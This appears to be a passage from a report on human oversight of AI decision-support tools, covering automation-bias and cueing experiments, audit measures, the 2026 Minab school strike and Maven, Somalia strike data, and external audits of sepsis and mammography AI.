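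A switching rate can't establish this by itself, because it counts changes from wrong to right along with changes from right to wrong. A rate of 16% could mean good judgement or stubbornness. The explanation does have some support, because among people who had done badly in practice, the share of consequential switches that were improvements rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. But the evidence is thin at the upper end, since three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran up to about 0.9.

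Difficulty and self-confidence also affected how often people switched. They switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those who had got all five practice rounds wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% of those who had got all five right. This is slightly worrying for an armed force, because reviewers will probably rely on the software most when the picture is poor, which is also when a detector is likely to make more mistakes.

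### Missing what the machine did not flag

The aircraft experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. Visual search experiments come closer to measuring them. Participants look for targets in a scene while a cue, such as an arrow or a box, points to some of the targets.

Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, describes a standard model of why cues help. If a person inspects objects one at a time and stops on finding the target, the average search time is

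*T* = *a* + *tN*/2,

where *N* is the number of objects, *t* is the time needed to inspect one of them, and *a* is the time needed to confirm and respond. The division by two reflects the fact that, on average, the target turns up halfway through. If there is no target, the person must inspect everything, which takes *a* + *tN*. A perfect cue reduces the search to a single object and the time to *a* + *t*.

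Suppose an image tile contains 40 objects, one of them a launcher, and a reviewer needs a quarter of a second to check each object and one second to respond. Finding the launcher takes 6 seconds on average without a cue and 1.25 seconds with one. Checking the whole tile for anything else of interest would still take 11 seconds. The reviewer saves time by skipping the other 39 objects, and so misses anything of interest among them.

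Cues can make a search much faster and more accurate, and any case against cueing reviewers has to account for these benefits. *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi sensory cues* (2013) describes a test in which 60 people searched several screens for targets. When they received touch and sound cues together, they searched more than 43% faster, missed 86% fewer targets and made over 77% fewer false reports than without cues.

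*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) measured a drawback of cueing targets. Eight soldiers and eight civilians searched hilly virtual terrain for tanks, soldiers and land mines, using a simulated helmet display. An arrow pointed to every tank and half of the mines, but to none of the soldiers. Occasionally a nuclear device appeared close to a tank or a soldier. The researchers told participants that reporting the device took priority over everything else, and had adjusted the contrast so that it stood out more than the ordinary targets.

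The arrows helped people find mines much faster without making them less accurate. People also found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. The most important object in the scene was a nuclear device. People found it 72% of the time when it was near a soldier, who had no arrow, but only 53% of the time when an arrow was directing them to a tank nearby.

Even without an arrow nearby, people in the experiment missed the device 28% of the time, which suggests that rare and unexpected things are easy to overlook whatever the software does. When a cued target was also present, they missed the device 47% of the time. The arrow may not account for the whole increase, since the neighbouring object also changed from a soldier to a tank. The procedure probably contributed too, because reporting one target ended the trial, so anyone who reported the tank first could not report the device. That makes the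 experiment a less pure test of attention but arguably more like a review queue, where an analyst who has dealt with the object the software marked moves on to the next image. Radiologists face a similar temptation when software marks a suspected tumour on a scan.

Yeh and Wickens later varied the reliability of the cues in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001). Sixteen military personnel flew a simulated unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets. Cues again helped them find expected targets and drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the cues were right 75% of the time than when they were always right. People apparently looked around more once they had reason to doubt the cue.

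More recent evidence for this narrowing of attention is weaker. Warden ran three experiments, using a wide desktop display, an augmented-reality headset and a virtual-reality simulation. Cues made searches more efficient in all of them, and people tended to follow cues that pointed to the wrong object. But there was only a trend towards more misses when a high-priority target had no cue. Together, the experiments make it plausible that reviewers will miss targets the machine hasn't cued, but they don't provide a miss rate that applies to analysts looking at satellite images.

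More reliable software may make reviewers worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software can still reduce the number of false approvals. In the launcher example, 260 of the 500 suggestions are wrong and reviewers approve 10% of those, which gives 26 false approvals. If an improved system made only 25 wrong suggestions in 500, and complacent reviewers approved half of them, there would be 12 or 13 false approvals, even though each error would be five times as likely to get through. The danger is greatest if reviewers get used to the improved system and its accuracy then drops, for instance because the fighting has moved to different terrain.

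### Overriding software at work

Laboratory participants have little at stake and know little about the case in front of them. Staff who screen calls to child-protection hotlines decide whether an allegation of abuse or neglect needs investigating, and some see a computer-generated risk score when they decide. One such tool had a fault that made it display wrong scores in some cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment. They knew which scores were wrong, so they could check whether staff overrode the tool more often in those cases.

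Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova call these "corrective overrides" in a later version of the paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The result is good evidence that people in such jobs don't simply accept whatever the computer recommends.

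Whether military reviewers would do as well depends on what else they can see. A call screener has the allegation and can notice when a low score does not fit a frightening report. An analyst who receives only a label and a confidence score has nothing to compare them with. The kind of error also matters, because a fault that produces a score at odds with the case may be easier to notice than the ordinary mistakes of a model working as designed. Even if reviewers override wrong scores more often than correct ones, they may still accept many wrong scores.

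Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to study how they use such scores. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. Records of decisions alone could easily hide this. If a caseworker ignores a middling score but happens to make the decision it pointed to, the file shows agreement even though the score had no influence. An auditor who calculates one average agreement rate will mix these cases with those in which the score determined the decision.

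*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

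"The better of the two" is a demanding standard, and a team can fail it while still outperforming people who have no software. It also assumes a single scale of performance, which targeting doesn't have. The reviewers in the launcher example fail to approve 24 real launchers, but they prevent 234 of the 260 false approvals that would occur if every suggestion went forward unchecked. Most people would consider that worthwhile if an approval could lead to a strike, but judged only by the number of launchers found, the reviewers made things worse.

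### What an audit can measure

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) defines effective oversight as the ability to detect wrong or inadequate outputs and intervene appropriately. On that definition, the central measure is how often reviewers agree with the machine when it is wrong, which in the launcher example is 26 out of 260, or 10%. Auditors also need the rate of agreement when the machine is right (216 out of 240, or 90%), because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect score on the first measure. Both measures require somebody to establish the truth about at least a sample of items, for instance by planting test items whose answers are already known.

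These rates measure how well reviewers perform with the software, but not how the software changes their judgement. To measure that change, an auditor needs judgements made before and after the suggestion appears. Suppose the launcher reviewers had first looked at the same 500 tiles without any boxes, and had identified 204 of the 240 launchers and wrongly marked 13 of the 260 empty tiles. With the boxes, they approve 216 launchers and 26 empty tiles, a net increase of 12 correct approvals and 13 false ones. The auditor should also count individual switches, because a net gain of 12 launchers could come from 12 corrections and no new misses, or from 30 corrections and 18 launchers that reviewers had recognised without the boxes but rejected with them.

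Asking a reviewer for two judgements takes longer, and people may defend the answer they gave first. Auditors can instead assign reviewers at random to two groups, give both groups the same tiles but only one the boxes, and compare the results. This keeps the task close to normal work, but it shows only the average effect, since nobody can know what a particular reviewer would have decided in the other group. The same design can measure omissions if some tiles contain a second object that the software has left unmarked. If the group with boxes reports fewer of those objects, the boxes are drawing attention away from the rest of the picture.

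Time per item is the easiest measure to collect, but it is also the most easily misread. Reports that reviewers in Gaza had only seconds for each target caused an outcry, though Kahn and colleagues consider those reports likely to be incorrect. A short time may indicate carelessness or an expert looking at an obvious launcher, and a long time may only mean that the reviewer took a break. The search model gives a rough way to interpret these times. With the numbers used earlier, a reviewer who typically spends two seconds on a tile has time to check the box and very little else. Practised people can often recognise things at a glance, so the auditor should calibrate this estimate by timing the same reviewers on tiles without boxes.

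Variation in review time may be more informative than the average. Careful reviewers should usually slow down for blurred pictures, unusual objects and suggestions that turn out to be wrong. A reviewer who spends the same two seconds on everything is probably not examining much. But extra time does not ensure better checking. Faas and colleagues asked people to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to cover 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

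### Why a high approval rate proves so little

The figure that an organisation is most likely to have already is the share of suggestions that its reviewers approve. A supplier may present 95% approval as proof that the software is accurate, while a critic may present it as proof that the reviewers are a rubber stamp. The number is compatible with both. If *p* is the share of suggestions that are right, *r* the share of right suggestions that reviewers approve, and *w* the share of wrong ones that they approve, then

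approval rate = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*.

An auditor who has only the approval rate has one equation with three unknowns. Two very different operations can both approve 475 suggestions out of 500:

| | Accurate software, careful reviewers | Launcher software, careless reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right suggestions | 470 | 240 |
| Right suggestions approved | 468 | 228 |
| Wrong suggestions | 30 | 260 |
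| Wrong suggestions approved | 7 | 247 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 1.5% | 52% |

The reviewers in the right-hand column approve 95% of suggestions whether or not there is a launcher, so their review adds no information. Those in the left-hand column reject 23 of the 30 wrong suggestions. A low approval rate is equally ambiguous. The reviewers in the original example approve only 48% of what they see, mostly because more than half of it is empty ground.

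Changes in the approval rate over time are no easier to interpret. If engineers raise the detector's threshold, its precision will usually rise, and the approval rate will rise too, even if the reviewers work as before. The rate will also rise if the reviewers get tired and stop checking. To tell these causes apart, the auditor has to go back to the pictures and count how many suggestions were right, without relying on the reviewers' verdicts.

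## What do the Minab school strike and earlier cases show?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and US targeting data still listed the school building as part of the base. Because planners had used Maven to prepare the day's targets, critics blamed AI for the strike. Others replied that people had made the mistake and that better software might have prevented it.

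The Pentagon's investigation might settle the matter, but the Pentagon had not published it by late October. Outsiders have satellite images, the school's online traces, and the accounts of anonymous officials, some of whom may have reasons to shift the blame. Outsiders can put the steps in order and ask which record would show what happened at each one.

Even the number of deaths depends on who counted. In March, Iranian officials gave a toll of at least 175, most of them children, according to The New York Times (2026). Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died, Reuters (2026) reported. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, according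 to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), which records civilian harm, also counts at least 157 killed, and at least 95 wounded. (The last two counts may not be independent, since Airwars last updated its page about three weeks after the UN mission reported.)

### How a school stayed on the target list

The building originally belonged to the base. A visual investigation by The New York Times found that a fence separated the two by 2016. Satellite images also showed that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that it had gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The building's use as a school was also visible online. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes a local business listing and dozens of photographs of the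 pupils.

The US military keeps its official target records in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says that MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Old entries were a known problem. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

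In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the Minab site and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to MIDB. The note never reached the people who planned the strike. Published accounts don't establish whether the analyst recognised a school or only saw that something had changed. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asks why the department "ignored" the analyst's concerns, but nobody there may have read the note. In that case, the fault lies in the separation of the databases. If somebody did read it and dismissed it, the fault lies in that person's judgement or in the rules for handling objections. The tool's access records should show whether anyone read it.

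People reviewed the building several times after that, and nobody corrected the entry. Kaine writes that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target. Repeated approvals may add little evidence if the reviewers all start from the same entry, so an auditor would want to know whether any of them had consulted a new source.

The military may not have needed a newer image to identify the school. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found a football pitch, painted walls and playground markings in a commercial image from 2018. If both reports are right, the military's image probably already showed a school, unless its resolution was poor. A reviewer who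 had first read the label "military" might still have mistaken the schoolyard for a barracks yard.

The DIA sent Central Command data that coded the building as a military target, and officers there used it to create coordinates, according to The New York Times. Central Command is responsible for checking the data it receives. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to compare it with material from NGA, the satellite-imagery agency. In March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, points out that a military lawyer working from the same outdated code would not have found the error.

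There was another chance to catch the error just before the war. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor report, people review planned targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they commonly ask for a computer-vision check that compares old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one at Minab. The weakness of this procedure is that the comparison that would reveal a change happens only after a person has noticed something odd. The reviewers were also busy, as hundreds of new locations had reportedly been added to the lists of potential targets in the preceding weeks, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*.

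It is also unclear whether Central Command requested target vetting, the optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Either officers skipped the safeguard designed for this kind of mistake, or whoever did the vetting missed a school that had a website. Any request and reply would be in writing, so someone with access to the records could quickly find out which happened.

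In July, CNN cited three sources as saying that senior officials had received warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. Two of the sources told CNN that commanders went ahead despite the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

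It is unclear from published accounts whether any alert concerned the school in particular. If most of the Iranian entries carried the same alert, it gave commanders no reason to single out Minab, and they could have acted on it only by vetting the whole list again. That would have been slow, but most of these targets could not have moved in the meantime.

The accounts even disagree about the number of missiles. The UN mission and Bloomberg count two, while Just Security, writing earlier, counts three. It reports that after the first missile hit, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second then hit. It also asks whether anyone reassessed the target between impacts or whether all the missiles were programmed in advance. Launch records would settle both that question and the number of missiles.

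### Was the software to blame?

Officials and the company have given five main explanations.

| Account | Who spoke | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, 11 March | People briefed on the preliminary inquiry | Nobody double-checked outdated DIA data. New technology was unlikely to be the cause. |
| Semafor (Albergotti), 18 March | Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign | Analysts missed changes in the imagery and public information about the school. People were to blame, not AI. |
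| CNN (Cohen), July | Three anonymous sources | Commanders bypassed warnings that the data was old. |
| Bloomberg (Torpey), September | Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry | The intelligence was bad, the imagery was old, and some staff relied too much on Maven. |
| Palantir (Torpey), September | A company spokesperson | There is no evidence that the software was at fault. |

Part of the disagreement comes from conflating the origin of the false entry with the failure to catch it. Nobody has produced evidence that software created the entry. People classified the building as military, probably correctly at the time, and failed to update the record. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says the school was on an "AI-generated target list", which could still be true in a narrower sense, since software may have selected an old entry for the day's list. Accounts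 also differ on what Claude, the language model in Maven, did. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times says it does not directly create targets but helps officers identify points of interest.

Bloomberg's sources mostly described the failure to catch the mistake. They said staff put the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, although it isn't clear why. If so, automation bias led to an error of omission, because they took the absence of a warning as reassurance. Maven had also cut the time needed to compile a target list from hours to minutes, leaving less time for anyone to become suspicious.

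These officials worked on the inquiry and spoke six months after the strike, so they probably knew more than those who spoke to reporters in March. But someone who skipped a check has a motive to say afterwards that the computer was supposed to do it. Their account may also conflict with CNN's. If warnings about old data appeared in Maven itself, it is unclear why its users were still waiting for one. If the warnings appeared on a different platform, both accounts could be right, because planners looking at a target in Maven may not have seen the warning about it. A record of what each user's screen displayed would resolve this.

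Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at satellite imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. This is a good argument for building a tool that makes such checks, but it does not show that Maven was harmless. Maven apparently did not make these checks, and it may have made planners less inclined to make them themselves. Just Security similarly warns that if Maven took in the old codes without verifying them, it may have "laundered" the mistake by making it look like the result of fresh analysis.

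Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government keeps primary responsibility for the data. That may be a correct reading of the contracts, but it makes it more alarming that some users thought the software would find bad intelligence. The DIA's data also went to a command that was supposed to verify it. An auditor could have discovered this before the war by asking each party who checks the age of a record, or by planting a few out-of-date entries and seeing who noticed.

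Mistakes of this kind can happen without machine learning. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, an airstrike killed three people at the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA, using outdated maps, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

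The software changes how quickly planners can turn old entries into strikes. Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the first day, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets, left less time for further confirmation. One known error in 1,000 targets gives a minimum error rate of about 0.1%. A strike on an empty warehouse that had once been a barracks would probably have attracted no attention, and nobody has published a check of a random sample of the other targets.

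### What happened after the strike

Cohen's sources describe three stages of damage assessment. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the missiles hit and damaged the intended target. They were complete within a week and indicated that the US was responsible. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered this stage by early July. A US official told CNN that an independent investigation had replaced it and that the two could not run at the same time. Another source said they could have.

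The sources also said that Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, so only a handful of officers could see it. If that is true, commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the mistake. The DIA may have had its own reason for caution. A year earlier, it had done a third-stage assessment of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites without an explicit request. The assessment contradicted President Trump's claims of success, and the agency's director later lost the job.

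The investigator, a general from outside Central Command, submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress. Representative Jason Crow asked on 13 October for a publication date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The US has not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

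The UN mission published its findings, concluding that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Torpey describes the crime as an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes describes it as an attack on a civilian object. Just Security had earlier argued that a mistake based on stale data would probably fall short of a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, because prosecutors must show intent and knowledge. It considered dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge. But its analysis assumed that nobody had specifically warned commanders about the building, so the content of the alerts that CNN described matters for the law as well as for the audit.

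Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source material and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

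These changes directly address the mistake at Minab, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. To judge how well they work, an auditor would need the new check's precision and recall. Recall matters most, because users now have much more reason to assume that a target without a flag is sound. Maven also can't correct the official databases, so the same error can return in the next target list unless a person fixes the entry.

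### Strikes with an unknown role for AI

People knew from the start to ask about AI at Minab, but not in the case of the vehicle that Maven detected about 300 metres from the compound during the 2019 Baghdadi raid near Barisha, Syria. The military rejected the claim of the survivor, Barakat, then opened a second review in response to an investigation by the US broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Shabibi recounts that Maven's part became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book.

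Outsiders examined the attack for nearly seven years without knowing that software had drawn attention to the vehicle. They could not ask what label and confidence score the software had displayed, or how long the commander had considered them. The answers might not support Barakat's claim. But a vehicle that suddenly appears on a screen during a raid may look more suspicious than one already watched for an hour, and a review that omits the detection can't test for this effect.

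Central Command itself may not know when AI played a part. A US strike in Iraq in 2024 killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The command told Airwars that there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting process, then said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of 85 that an official had described as AI-assisted. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not cover the technology used to choose targets. The military later acknowledged al-Rawi's death and sent condolences to the family, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. Without a record of which strikes used AI, even an accurate count of civilian deaths can't show whether the software makes them more or less likely.

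### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars and The Intercept ran into this problem when they looked for a broader pattern. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven's computer vision arrived there, in December 2017, with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts. (The last row of the table follows from the first two.)

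| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

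The increase from about 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 32 of 153 (slightly more than one in five) is weak evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous. If the true risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in four.

Policy also changed around the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Each of these changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths without any software.

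Adjusting for the number of strikes doesn't solve the problem. Maven was meant to find more targets and speed up targeting, so the software may have caused some of the additional strikes. An analyst could compare the months between the rule change and Maven's arrival with the months that followed, but the first period was short and would contain few strikes. Comparing strikes with and without AI in the same months and under the same rules would be better, but this requires the record that the Pentagon rarely releases. The Intercept accepts that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

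According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The counts for the later period therefore probably combine two organisations' work, and an apparent change in casualties could reflect a change in how thoroughly people looked for them. Reporters can sometimes find better information. The Pentagon doubted that anyone would ever identify the victims of one strike made under the loosened rules, but The Intercept (2023) interviewed seven of their relatives in Mogadishu.

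According to Manson's book, the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. "Accuracy" could also mean precision or recall, and low precision would pose quite different dangers from low recall.

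The Intercept is right in its narrower conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, as its advocates claim it did. There is also no good evidence that it increased harm. Repeating the comparison would be even harder today. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), by Dave DeCamp, reports that US Africa Command counts at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 but stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

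### Records and checks

In most of these cases, somebody already had information that could have exposed the problem. The table lists a record as missing if it is absent from public accounts, although it may exist in a secret file. The last column is a judgement about which checks would probably have worked, since nobody has tried them on these cases.

| Failure | Record that existed | Record that was missing | Check that could have caught it |
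|---|---|---|---|
| Minab: the target entry went out of date | Satellite images and the school's website | The date when somebody last confirmed the building's use | Regular comparison of entries with current images and public maps |
| Minab: the 2019 note did not reach planners | The note | A link from the note to the target entry | A hold on any target with an unanswered note |
| Minab: reviewers kept approving the entry | The repeated approvals | The evidence each reviewer consulted | Review by somebody who had not seen the existing label |
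| Minab: commanders bypassed warnings | The alerts that CNN's sources described | Who dismissed them and why, and whether anyone requested vetting | Compulsory vetting of targets based on old intelligence |
| Minab: some staff expected Maven to flag stale data | Officials' accounts from the inquiry | A list, known to users, of what Maven did and did not check | Out-of-date test entries planted before the war |
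| Minab: commanders could not learn from the strike | The first two damage assessments and the investigator's interviews | The third assessment | A third assessment that starts automatically after serious civilian harm |
| Barisha: forces attacked a vehicle whose occupants may have been civilians | Maven's detection and the survivor's account | Published evidence of who was inside | A second source on the occupants before the attack |
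| Iraq and Somalia: nobody could isolate the effect of AI | Counts of strikes and civilian deaths | Which strikes used AI, and for what | A note of AI use in every strike file, then a comparison under the same rules |

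## How have civilian decision-support systems been audited, and what was found?

Hospitals, police forces and governments have already tried several of these checks on comparable civilian software, which ranks patients, X-rays, faces or job applicants and leaves the decision to a person. Whether the same methods would work on a targeting system depends mostly on whether auditors have access to the records, ground truth, the authority to demand answers, and a large number of similar cases.

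### Outside validation of a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that causes about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018, Epic Systems, a hospital-records software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although the formula was proprietary and the favourable test results came from Epic.

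Researchers at the University of Michigan then compared the scores with their own hospital's records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The software raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and only 843 of those involved sepsis. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases (its recall), and 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis (its precision). Doctors had often acted already, as only 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis it flagged had gone without timely antibiotics.

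Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would lower the model's recall, which was already poor. The two sides also disagreed about ground truth. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but says its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes, was imprecise and had little clinical meaning.

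A later study of 77,000 patients at the same hospital found that the model was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they had ordered. The researchers measured how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did this 87% of the time when they used scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only scores from before the first order for a blood culture.

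A targeting system could easily develop the same fault. If analysts who suspect a site order extra satellite passes over it, and the software treats frequent passes as evidence, their suspicion will raise the score. An auditor can check for this by using only the scores from before anyone took an interest in the site, provided that they were stored with timestamps.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The old version kept running silently, so both versions scored the same patients. The new one did better at every site. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, its precision was between 13% and 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the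 old version. However, the new version's threshold for catching 60% of cases was 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could have got a very different result.

The 60% recall also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count, because the software can't give a reliable score that early without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses lowers recall there to about 42%. The ground truth is again subject to verification bias, because Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised.

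Measured precision also depends on what is counted. For the second version, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a precision of 14.5% per hospital stay but about 4% per prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The same issue arises when overlapping images show the same launcher.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version. More than 100 organisations still used the first, and the publication of a bad result did not oblige them to stop.

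The researchers tested Epic's model without seeing its formula. They needed only stored scores, patients' records and the freedom to publish. An armed force could test a contractor's secret software in the same way if the contract allowed it. The main obstacle would be getting ground truth, because a hospital, unlike an intelligence agency, eventually learns the truth about most of its cases.

### A randomised trial of triage in breast screening

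None of the sepsis studies could show whether the alerts improved patient outcomes, which requires comparing similar groups with and without the software. The MASAI trial in Sweden made this comparison for software used for triage in breast screening.

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to AI-supported screening. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10, and two radiologists read those that scored 10 while one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer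 aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that the AI-supported method cut the reading workload by 44%.

The investigators had set a safety limit in advance, requiring screening with AI to find more than three cancers per 1,000 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that it found 6.1 per 1,000 in an early check, against 5.1 for standard reading. Cancers found at screening don't show what triage missed, so the investigators waited two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next.

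| | AI triage | Standard reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |

ecancer describes the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction, but it could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. What the investigators had set out to do was rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly succeeded. Even with 53,000 women in each group, the trial could show only that triage was not much worse on this measure.

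The gain in recall is statistically significant but hard to interpret. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening than the standard group, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Some of the other 65 were probably slow-growing cancers that would have been found later or never caused harm. Women in the standard group presumably had such cancers too, but these were not found and so were not counted in the total used to calculate that group's recall. If that group also had 420 cancers in total, its recall was 62% rather than 74%. The software's advantage in detection may therefore be larger than the published figures, but its benefit to patients is less certain.

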